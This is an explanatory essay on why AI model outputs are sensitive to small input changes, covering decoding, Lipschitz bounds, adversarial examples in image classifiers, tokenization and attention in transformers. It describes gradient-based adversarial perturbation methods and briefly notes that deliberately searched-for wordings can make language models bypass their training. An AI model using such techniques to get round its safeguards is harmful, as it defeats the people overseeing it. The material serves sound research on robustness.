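# Why AI behaviour is hard to predict: sensitivity to small input changes and what it means for control

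## What it means for an AI model's output to be sensitive

An AI model's sensitivity is how much its output changes for a given change in the input. The interesting cases are small changes, which researchers call perturbations, such as an extra space at the end of a question, a synonym in place of a word, or a few altered pixels in a photograph. Many perturbations shouldn't change the answer because they don't change what the question means, but large AI models sometimes answer the two versions quite differently.

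Much of the theory comes from work on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, show a photograph that a network correctly labels a peacock. After a change too faint for the eye to notice, the network labels the same photograph a scorpion. Numerical analysts have an older name for this problem, ill-conditioning, which means that a small change in a calculation's input can cause a large change in its output.

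Language models have since made the problem more general. They answer questions, write software and operate other programs, and the people who deploy them can test only some of the inputs that users will send. Testers have to infer from the prompts they tried how the model will respond to similar ones, and the more sensitive its output is to small changes in the prompt, the less reliable that inference is.

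### From text to a chosen token

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, defines a token as a word or part of a word, and notes that tokens often have spaces attached and can differ with capitalisation (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In English, tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but other languages are split into more tokens per word. In the textbook's example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

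Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model's first layer replaces that number with a vector, a long list of numbers. In the version that *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) describes, the model then adds a second vector for the token's position, since a word's meaning typically depends on where it is in the sentence. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes how the network's hidden layers then combine the vectors into one final vector, from which the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.

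The scores are called logits. They can be any real numbers, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

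The software must now pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring one, here "all". Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. A setting called temperature allows behaviour between these two. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, and a low value makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero, so people also call it temperature zero.

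The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, the most likely next word after "So long and thanks for all" is "the", with a probability of 0.77. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each chosen token therefore becomes part of the input to every later choice, so a difference of one token early in an answer can change the rest of it.

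### Sensitivity as a ratio

One measure of sensitivity is the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between the inputs that produced them. A ratio of 3 means the outputs are three times as far apart as the inputs.

The ratio will differ from one pair of inputs to another. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value it reaches anywhere in a region. In symbols, a function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if, for all inputs u and v in the region,

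‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖

where the double bars stand for a distance. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review what mathematicians know about this number in neural networks. For simple components they can state it exactly. Softmax has a constant of ½ (some earlier papers had put it at 1), so the probabilities never move more than half as far as the logits do. For components in sequence, the constants multiply to give an upper limit: two layers with constants of 2 and 3 have a joint constant of no more than 6.

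The sensitivity of a whole language model is much harder to bound. Nearly all current models are transformers, whose central operation, self-attention, lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors for others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard form of this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, because the rate of change depends on how spread out the other input vectors are, and nothing limits the spread. Confining the inputs to a bounded region restores a finite constant, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reasonably points out that real inputs come from a finite set anyway. But that paper's bound grows with the square root of the sequence length, so it guarantees less about a long prompt than about a short one.

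According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a plain feed-forward network, so no known method stays fast as the network grows, and the theoretical upper bounds are much larger than the true constant. The paper focuses on the local Lipschitz constant, which describes the neighbourhood of one particular input. This is often more useful, because a model may be stable around most prompts and very sensitive around a few, and a single constant for the whole input space reflects only those few.

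The Lipschitz constant measures the worst case. Average sensitivity measures the response to a typical small change, and it can be much lower. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 input numbers by either +1 or −1 and adds up the results, and every input is then shifted by 0.01. Somebody who knows the signs can choose the direction of each shift so that the total moves by 100. Somebody who chooses each direction by tossing a coin will typically move the total by about 1, because most of the shifts cancel. The worst-case change is larger by a factor of 100, the square root of the number of inputs. Bastounis and colleagues report a theorem of the same form for linear and quadratic classifiers, whose robustness to random perturbations exceeds their robustness to the worst ones by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. They conclude that stress-testing a system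 with only random changes is not enough.

So one person can call a model stable while another calls it fragile, and both can be right. Someone running a help desk whose customers phrase things in ordinary ways mostly cares about the average. Someone expecting an attacker, or a billion ordinary customers, cares about the worst case.

All of this requires a way to measure distance, which the mathematics does not supply. Bastounis and colleagues say that the sense in which a perturbation counts as small is "a matter of choice". For an image, one rule caps the change to each pixel, which permits a faint tint over the entire picture. Another adds up the changes over all pixels, which favours altering a few of them heavily. A picture can be close to the original by the first rule and far from it by the second.

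Choosing how to measure the size of a change is even harder for text. One can count the characters or tokens that differ, measure the distance between vectors inside the model, or ask people whether two sentences mean the same thing. These measures often disagree. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is unsafe" differ by two characters but have opposite meanings, while "Is it going to rain?" and "Should I expect wet weather?" share no words but mean roughly the same thing. Text also can't change gradually. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but even the smallest edit to a prompt adds, removes or replaces at least one whole token, along with the vector that represents it.

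### Two tokens nearly tied

Suppose a model has to answer a question with "Yes" or "No". The logit for "Yes" is 10.02, the logit for "No" is 10.00, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore. The probabilities then depend only on the difference between the two logits, so "Yes" has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.02), or about 50.5%, and "No" about 49.5%. Greedy decoding outputs "Yes" because it is the more probable token.

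A user rewords the question slightly, which raises the logit for "No" by 0.03, to 10.03. The probability of "No" rises by three quarters of a percentage point, to about 50.25%, so greedy decoding now selects "No".

How sensitive the model was in this case depends on whether we measure its probabilities or its greedy answer. The probabilities hardly changed, as the softmax constant of ½ guarantees. Under random sampling at the normal temperature, an observer would need something like 35,000 answers to each version of the question before the difference stood out clearly from chance. The greedy answer reversed completely, and one run of each version is enough to see it.

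The jump comes from the final step, which selects a single winner, and it builds up as the temperature T falls. Dividing the logits by T multiplies the distances between them by 1/T, so the Lipschitz constant for that division and softmax together is at most 1/(2T). This bound is ½ at T = 1 and 5 at T = 0.1, where the same rewording raises "No" from about 45% to 52.5%. The bound grows without limit as T approaches zero. Greedy decoding has no finite Lipschitz constant at a tie, however smooth the network before it is.

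Whether a given nudge flips the answer depends on the logit gap, the difference between the two highest scores. Here the gap was 0.02. In the textbook example, "all" led "the" by 0.3, so a shift of 0.03 in either score would not have changed the greedy choice. A flip at a tiny gap also shows that the first "Yes" scored only slightly higher than the alternative, which a reader can't tell from the word alone.

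A claim that a model is sensitive has to specify whether the output is the logits, the probabilities, the next token or the finished text. Finished texts also need their own measure of difference, which could compare wording or facts. For example, two summaries of the same article may share few sentences but agree on every fact.

### Other reasons an output is hard to predict

An AI model can surprise people without being sensitive to small changes in its input. The most common cause is random sampling, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. To detect sensitivity in a model that samples, an experimenter has to run each version of a prompt many times and check whether answers differ more between versions than within them. One answer per version is not enough, because the answers could differ through sampling alone.

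Jurafsky and Martin write that with greedy decoding, which switches sampling off, an identical context and model always produce the same string. In practice, the output may still vary at temperature zero because the arithmetic can round differently from one run to the next. This variation is called nondeterminism, and it comes from the computation rather than the prompt. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, either a rounding error or a rewording of the prompt can change the answer.

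Models can also behave unexpectedly on inputs unlike their training data. A model trained mostly on English news may do badly on medieval Latin, giving the same wrong answer however the question is reworded. This failure depends on how far one input is from the training data, whereas sensitivity concerns how much the output changes between two similar inputs. The two can overlap. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) treats deliberately perturbed images as a shift away from the training distribution, and a perturbation that makes a prompt unlike the training data would fall into both categories.

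Unpredictability can also come from ignorance alone. A sealed box that always displays the number 7 is unpredictable to anyone who has not yet looked at it, though its sensitivity is zero. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, use the standard statistical distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited information or modelling capacity and can in principle be reduced. The uncertainty that sensitivity causes in a deterministic model is epistemic, since anyone with the exact prompt and the exact model can run it and see the output. But people who plan a deployment seldom have the exact prompt. They know that customers will ask about refunds, but not how they will word the question. If the answer depends on the wording, it is effectively random from the planners' point of view.

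In the last case, an agent is hard to predict because it is more capable than the person watching it. A beginner playing against a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, or he would play as well as it does, but he can predict with great confidence that he will lose. Zhou and colleagues similarly observe that people cannot foresee every action a self-driving car will take on a journey, but don't need to if they can foresee whether it will arrive safely. This kind of unpredictability is compatible with very low sensitivity, since the chess program wins whatever colour the board is. It is also compatible with good control. Sensitivity threatens control more directly, because a small change in the input can change the outcome as well as the steps leading to it.

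A predictable system can also perform badly. Zhou and colleagues consider a program that sorts consumer complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one. Its accuracy is zero, but an observer can predict every failure.

### Which changes ought to matter

High sensitivity, meaning a large change in output relative to the change in input, is not a fault in itself. If the instruction "Delete the old backups" becomes "Do not delete the old backups", the output should change completely. By any measure that counts characters, a model that responds correctly is highly sensitive to this short edit, which is what its users want. Adding a space to the end of the original instruction, however, should not change the output.

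Adding a space to the end of a prompt changes the sequence of input vectors the model receives, even though the prompt means the same thing to a person. Tokens often include the space beside a word, so a trailing space may become a token of its own, in a place where the training text rarely had one. If this sensitivity is a fault, it is because the changes that matter inside the model differ from the changes that matter to the people using it.

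Jacobsen and colleagues define when a classifier is too sensitive by comparing it with an oracle, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the right answer, such as a human judge. A perturbation, or change to the input, is semantic if it changes the oracle's answer and a nuisance if it doesn't. A classifier is too sensitive when a nuisance perturbation changes its answer, and too invariant when a semantic one doesn't. A change to a prompt that preserves its meaning is a nuisance perturbation in this sense.

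The definition works well for pictures of peacocks but is harder to apply to language, because the oracle may have no single answer. Adding "please" to a prompt should perhaps change the tone of the reply, but certainly not its facts. A medical answer should usually change when the patient mentions being seventy. Most people would say that an assessment of a loan application should not change with the applicant's first name, though a statistician might reply that names carry information. In each case somebody has to decide which features of the output should depend on which features of the input, and two careful researchers could decide differently and so report different failure rates for the same model.

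The opposite fault, too little sensitivity, gets less attention. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated it with an image classifier that can run backwards as well as forwards. Its last layer keeps all the information in the picture, but the classifier uses only some of the numbers there, one for each category, and discards the rest. The researchers combined the category numbers from one image with the discarded numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new picture. To a person, the new picture looks like the second image, but the classifier gives it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The network was nearly as accurate as VGG19, a standard design, with a top-choice error rate of 29.5% against 28.7%. A different method of attack produced the same failure in a conventional network that cannot run backwards.

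They attribute much of the problem to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a classifier for finding features that predict the label but gives no extra reward for using all the relevant features. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which a network had to tell points on a small sphere from points on a sphere ten times larger, in 100 dimensions. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

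Reducing one fault can worsen the other. When developers train a classifier to keep its answer under any change up to a fixed size, some of those changes will be ones that should alter the answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance errors than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on models that came with a mathematical proof of stability. The attacks made small changes, within the range the proof covered, that altered the picture's category according to human labellers. The models kept their original answers, as the proof guaranteed, even though those answers were now wrong.

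These experiments tested image classifiers that are now several years old, so their error rates are not evidence of how often a present-day language model errs. The logic still applies to language models, because it requires only a system that gives answers and a judge who knows the right ones. A function that returns the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is useless. A developer who trains a language model to answer a thousand rewordings of an instruction identically should check, on those same prompts, that inserting "not" still reverses what the model does.

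## Why a small input change can shift a model's next prediction

Most explanations of why a small input change can have a large effect began with research on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it misclassify each one. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell the pictures from the originals. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

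The changes were small but specific. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, altering each pixel by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times larger made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the network still classified half of them correctly.

Many of the changes also worked on networks they weren't designed for. The researchers split the training digits into two halves and trained a separate network on each. They designed changes to fool the first network, enlarged them to about 0.1 per pixel, and showed the altered digits to the second. It got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% of digits altered by random noise of the same size. So the weakness could not be just an accident of one network's training.

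Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but, like the rational numbers among the reals, spread so densely that one lies close to almost any ordinary image. Others suspected that deep networks were so nonlinear that their outputs changed abruptly between training examples.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued nearly the opposite in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The earlier example with 10,000 inputs was linear, and changes that matched the signs of its weights moved the total 100 times as far as random ones. If the weights are ±0.1 instead of ±1, and each input still moves by 0.01, matching changes shift the total by 10 and random ones typically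 by about 0.1.

Whether a shift of 10 matters depends on how large the total was to begin with. Suppose the original inputs were about 1 in size, with signs unrelated to the weights. They would mostly cancel too, leaving a total of around √10,000 × 0.1 = 10. A 1% change to each input, if someone chooses the directions well, is then as large as the whole original total and can reverse its sign. Bastounis and colleagues give a similar argument to explain why networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The effect gets stronger as the number of inputs grows, even though no single input moves any further:

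| Number of inputs | Typical total before the change | Shift if aligned | Typical shift if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |

A deep network's gradient gives the rate at which its error would change as each pixel changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to move every pixel by the same small amount in the direction expected to increase the error. This method takes little computation, but it would work badly if the network's output curved sharply near the original image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can see changes of that size but can still read the digits. For one photograph, a change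 of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file records, changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a much larger classifier.

The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise offers little protection against adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±0.25 added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits. The error rate fell to 17.9% when they trained a somewhat larger network on adversarial digits instead.

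*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space is divided into many regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region, but the straight line between them crossed many regions, more than a line in a random direction did.

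That rules out exact linearity, but the argument that small contributions add up doesn't require it. The slope can change at every boundary between regions, and thousands of small contributions will still add up as long as the slope mostly keeps the same sign between the original input and the changed one.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

The adding-up argument does not explain why networks respond to directions that look meaningless to people, or why separately trained networks share them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that these directions carry real information about the label. Training rewards a classifier for predicting the label, so it can learn any pattern that helps, including patterns too faint for a person to notice.

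"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful features for a problem with two categories, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an opponent has altered each image, within a fixed limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A feature can be useful without being robustly useful, which makes it predictive but fragile.

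To show that such features exist, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each training image, they picked a new category at random, altered the image very slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to that category, and changed the label to match. To a person, the images looked like normal photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs.

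In a harder version, every image from one category received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would consistently have led to wrong answers. The new network still scored 43.7%. It must have learned mainly from the faint alterations, which means they contained patterns that also occur in real photographs. These fragile patterns also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same ones.

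Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated these experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also made altered images that fooled one network but not other copies of it trained from different random starting points. Networks trained on those images scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary photographs, about the same as guessing. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network and contain no general pattern. Random flips, crops and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of these single-network images, while 95% of the standard adversarial images kept the wrong one.

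The quirks matter most when the change is very small. Crawford and colleagues counted the successful attacks that moved the other copies' output less than a tenth as far as a real change of category would. These made up about 40% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, but almost none at 8/255. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flatter solutions, cut the 40% to 16% but did not increase the size of change needed to exploit the shared patterns. Retraining a model will therefore probably replace some of its weak points with new ones, while leaving those that come from the data. Ilyas and colleagues had noted that their results did not exclude other causes of weak points.

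It is harder to tell whether the fragile patterns are separate from the visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile ones by building a training set from the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, which they took as evidence that the vulnerability lies partly in the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new classifier kept only 2.0% accuracy against changes of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the robust network behind the training set. According to them, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had interpreted this gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a robust model. Crawford and colleagues instead argue that the fragile features came back, because a network can build visible features out of many fragile ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly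 argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns entangled with visible ones, and so are more meaningful than they look.

None of these experiments used text, but the mechanism only requires a training objective that rewards prediction. Punctuation, capitals and layout help predict what comes next in real documents. The same question can appear in an exam paper and in a chat message, and different kinds of answer usually follow. Training therefore tends to make a language model respond to the layout, whether or not its users want that.

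### Geometry in high dimensions

Other researchers argue that some sensitivity is unavoidable whatever patterns a classifier uses, because of how distances behave when inputs have many dimensions. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. A point belongs to class A if its first coordinate is positive and to class B if it is negative, so the border between the classes is the equator.

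The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/n. In 10,000 dimensions, the first coordinate is typically about 0.01 in either direction. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average, shows that at most 1% of the points have a first coordinate larger than 0.1 in either direction. Nearly every point is therefore a short step from the other class, although the poles are a full unit from the border.

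In this example, though, a point that crosses the equator really does change class, so a classifier is correct to change its answer there. A related theorem in the same survey avoids this problem by putting the two classes on concentric spheres, so that a point can move around its own sphere without changing class. If a model misclassifies even a small fixed fraction of a sphere, the average point on that sphere is only around 1/√n away from an error.

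These results depend on how the data are distributed, and photographs do not fill a sphere evenly. Human vision also seems to be a counterexample, since people classify photographs accurately and an invisible change doesn't make them mistake a peacock for a scorpion. Bastounis and colleagues also report more encouraging theorems. For some data, every accurate network of a certain size is unstable, but a larger one can be both accurate and stable. For other data, perfectly accurate networks can be stable or unstable even when their weights are almost identical, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which kind they have. Theorists are still extending results of this kind, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

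In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimated how much larger a network has to be to be stable. Suppose a network with p parameters fits N training examples, each consisting of d numbers, closely enough to memorise some of the noise in their labels. For a broad class of data, its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, must then be at least of the order of √(Nd/p). Fitting N examples takes roughly N parameters, which gives a constant of around √d or more. Getting the constant down to about 1 takes roughly N × d parameters. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, a network with about 60,000 parameters would have a constant of at least about 28, and reducing it to about 1 would take about 47 million parameters.

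This is a lower limit on sensitivity, so extra parameters make a smooth network possible but do not guarantee that training will find one. The limit also applies only to networks that have memorised noise. Developers often train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times, and the model cannot reproduce most of it, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a modern chatbot.

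### Growth and decay from layer to layer

A change to the input passes through every layer before it reaches the output, and each layer can stretch or shrink it. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole et al., 2016) and *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz et al., 2016) analyse this effect in very wide networks with random weights. Each layer multiplies its input by the weights, which pushes two similar inputs apart, and then applies a function that squashes large values, which brings them closer together.

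For two nearly identical inputs, each layer multiplies the square of the distance between them by a number χ:

χ = σ² × (average of φ′²)

Here σ² is the variance of the weights, scaled for the width of the layer, and φ′ is the slope of the squashing function. The two inputs converge if χ is below 1 and separate exponentially if it is above 1, which the researchers call the chaotic phase. Small departures from 1 matter in a deep network. If the distance grows by 10% at each layer, it is about 117 times as large after 50 layers, unless the squashing limits it first, while shrinking by 10% at each layer leaves only about half a per cent of it.

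Either extreme is bad for learning, because similar inputs soon look unrelated in the first case and all inputs soon look the same in the second. Schoenholz and colleagues found that very deep networks could learn only when χ was close to 1. This suggests that a deep network that trains well usually starts near the boundary, with little tendency to amplify or remove small differences.

These calculations describe networks before training, and training can make a network stretch some directions much more than others. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of the eight main layers of a trained AlexNet could stretch a change. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, even without counting the normalisation layers. A change would grow that much only if it left each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues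 warn that large limits don't show that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out. Developers can lower the limits during training, but Bastounis and colleagues note that in some situations this must make the classifier less accurate.

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. These connections moderate both growth and decay, so the formula for χ doesn't apply to transformers unchanged.

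### How an edit enters a transformer

A change that looks small on the page may already be large when it reaches a language model's first layer. A typo can split a familiar word into several unusual tokens, each with its own vector, and shift every later token by one or more positions. The effect varies with the model. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as a single token.

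*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how far different edits moved the vectors inside 11 language models. In most cases, typos moved them furthest, formatting changes such as a doubled space or a misplaced capital came next, and replacing one to three words with equivalents moved them least. A paraphrase alters more letters than a typo, but it usually swaps one familiar token for another. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether reordering tokens has a larger effect than swapping in a synonym.

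Tokenization explains why a small edit to the text can make a large change to the model's input, but later layers can still undo that change. If the training text contains "recieve" often enough, a model can learn to treat it like "receive".

The later layers mix information between tokens through self-attention. To update one token's vector, the network scores every token in the text by multiplying the two tokens' vectors number by number and adding up the products. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the network uses them to average the vectors. The vectors therefore determine both the weights and the values being averaged.

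A small example shows why this makes the sensitivity unlimited. Suppose each vector is a single number, the token being updated is 0, and the other two are +10 and −10. All three scores are zero, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first token changes to 0.01, its scores with the other two become 0.1 and −0.1, their weights become about 0.37 and 0.30, and the average rises to 0.67. The output has moved 67 times as far as the input. If the other tokens are +a and −a, the ratio for a very small change is (2a² + 1)/3, which is 1 for a = 1 and 6,667 for a = 100. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds this ratio in every case. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proved the general result and also proposes a variant that bases scores on distances and has a finite constant.

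In practice, transformers rescale their vectors before each attention step, which limits how far apart the vectors can be. The proof shows that the attention formula alone doesn't limit how much a small input change can affect its output, but ordinary prompts may not come anywhere near the extreme cases.

### Whether paraphrases drift apart inside the model

Liu and Chu use a standard approximation from calculus to explain why prompts with the same meaning can lead to different predictions. Let h₀ and h₁ be the internal vectors that a model has computed for two such prompts at some layer, and let Δh be the difference between them. Let π be the probability of a particular next token, such as the letter of the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the rest of the network as linear near h₀, so that

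change in log π ≈ (gradient of log π at h₀) · Δh

The size of a dot product is never more than the product of the two lengths, so this gives

|change in log π| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖

at least approximately. Liu and Chu followed both quantities through the layers. In Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, on a set of science questions, the gradient was smaller in the later layers, but the distance between the paraphrases grew from almost 0 to about 70. The product of the two increased. They contrast this with an image classifier whose middle layers moved pictures of the same category closer together, and conclude that language models disperse similar inputs instead of clustering them. Within each family of models, a higher bound also went with higher measured sensitivity to prompts.

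The actual effect can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and Δh has length 70. The bound is 7, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100, but the prediction changes that much only if the gradient and Δh point along the same line. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the typical change would be about 7/√3,000, or 0.13. The same reasoning applied to the linear example, with pixels instead of vectors inside the model. The approximation is also least reliable when Δh is large, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that treating such a complex function as linear may introduce errors.

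The growth in distance is also hard to interpret. Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before comparing them, but distances of 70 are possible only without this rescaling. Vectors in a transformer generally get longer in later layers as each layer adds its output, so two prompts' vectors can move further apart even if the angle between them stays the same.

Some of the prompts also differed in more than small ways. Of the 12 templates, some ended with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural continuation. Others ended with the last answer option, after which a new line or a sentence would be just as natural. The probability of the correct letter should differ between the two kinds of template. This may partly explain why the template accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did in 9 of the 11 models.

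The steering experiment is more direct. Partway through processing one prompt, Liu and Chu replaced the model's internal vector with the one from its paraphrase and let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5 with four billion parameters, the average difference in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49, a factor of about 12. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through, to 1.06 when they replaced it halfway through, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, when they replaced it three quarters of the way through.

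Copying internal vectors from one run to another made the outputs more alike. This shows that the internal difference causes much of the difference in output, which the correlation alone could not show. But copying was bound to have some effect, because everything a model computes passes through its internal vectors. The difference in output never reached zero, probably because later layers could still draw on information from the original prompt elsewhere in the network. The experiment does not show whether the dispersal is unusual or whether any network that distinguishes between prompts would have it too.

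Qin and colleagues looked for the instability in how a model combines words. They measured the joint effect of a group of words by masking them in every combination. For "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the joint effect is the model's score with both words, minus the score with only "green", minus the score with only "hand", plus the score with neither. In one example, they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a multiple-choice prompt asking which animal does not lay eggs. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong one.

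In Qin and colleagues' case studies, 60% to 80% of the important joint effects changed sign or changed substantially in size even when the answer stayed the same. They see this as hidden instability, but the changes may mostly cancel, which would make the model's answer more stable than its parts. Their finding that larger groups of words are less stable may also come partly from the method, since measuring a group of four words means adding and subtracting 16 separate scores, each with its own fluctuations.

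Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found less internal instability in larger models, in models further trained on example answers, and when the prompt included worked examples. The largest model Liu and Chu tested has four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so their results may overstate the sensitivity of current models.

### Low average sensitivity in transformers

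Some theory predicts that transformers should be fairly stable. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) considers functions that give a yes-or-no answer about a string of zeros and ones. It measures a function's sensitivity by counting the digits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, then averaging this count over all strings. The extreme case is parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd. Flipping any digit changes the answer, so for 20 digits the average is 20.

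Transformers have trouble learning parity, especially in a way that generalises to longer strings, even though weights that compute it exist. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer's output depends on many parts of a long input, as parity does, its weights lie at an isolated point, where changing them slightly ruins the result. Training seldom reaches such points, so it favours functions with low average sensitivity. If the same holds for text, most changes to a single word should have little effect on the model's prediction.

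A model with this bias can still be very sensitive to changes in particular inputs. For example, suppose a password check accepts exactly one string of 20 binary digits. At that string, flipping any digit changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 20, the same as for parity. Each of the 20 strings one digit away has a sensitivity of 1, and the other million or so strings have a sensitivity of 0. The average is 40 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.00004. A bias towards low average sensitivity would therefore do little to rule out this function, even though it is as sensitive as possible at one input.

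The average also covers every possible string, but the prompts people write are a tiny and unusual selection of them. A model could be stable on almost all strings and still be sensitive to small changes in those prompts.

Ordinary rewording also changes answers more often when more of them have a small logit gap. Someone who searches for the most damaging wording can produce a much larger shift and overcome a much larger gap. Such attacks can make language models do things their developers trained them not to do, even when the models handle ordinary rewording well.

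## How small differences grow over long outputs

Because each token a language model writes becomes part of its input, one changed token early in a long answer can alter most of the wording that follows.

Suppose two runs of a model have produced the same hundred tokens, and at the next position one run picks "but" and the other picks "and". Self-attention lets every later position draw on that token's vector, so the two runs now compute different logits. They still choose the same token when the gap between the top logits is wide, but they may choose different ones when it is narrow, and each further difference makes the two texts less alike.

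After the first split, the size of the original cause no longer matters much. A rounding error may have changed one score only slightly, yet once it has turned "but" into "and", the runs differ by a whole word, as if somebody had edited the text by hand.

### How soon two runs separate

Let p be the chance that two runs, identical so far, choose different tokens at the next position. If p is the same at every position and the positions are independent, the chance that the runs have separated within n tokens is

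1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of a different choice per token | Within 100 tokens | Within 1,000 tokens | Within 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |

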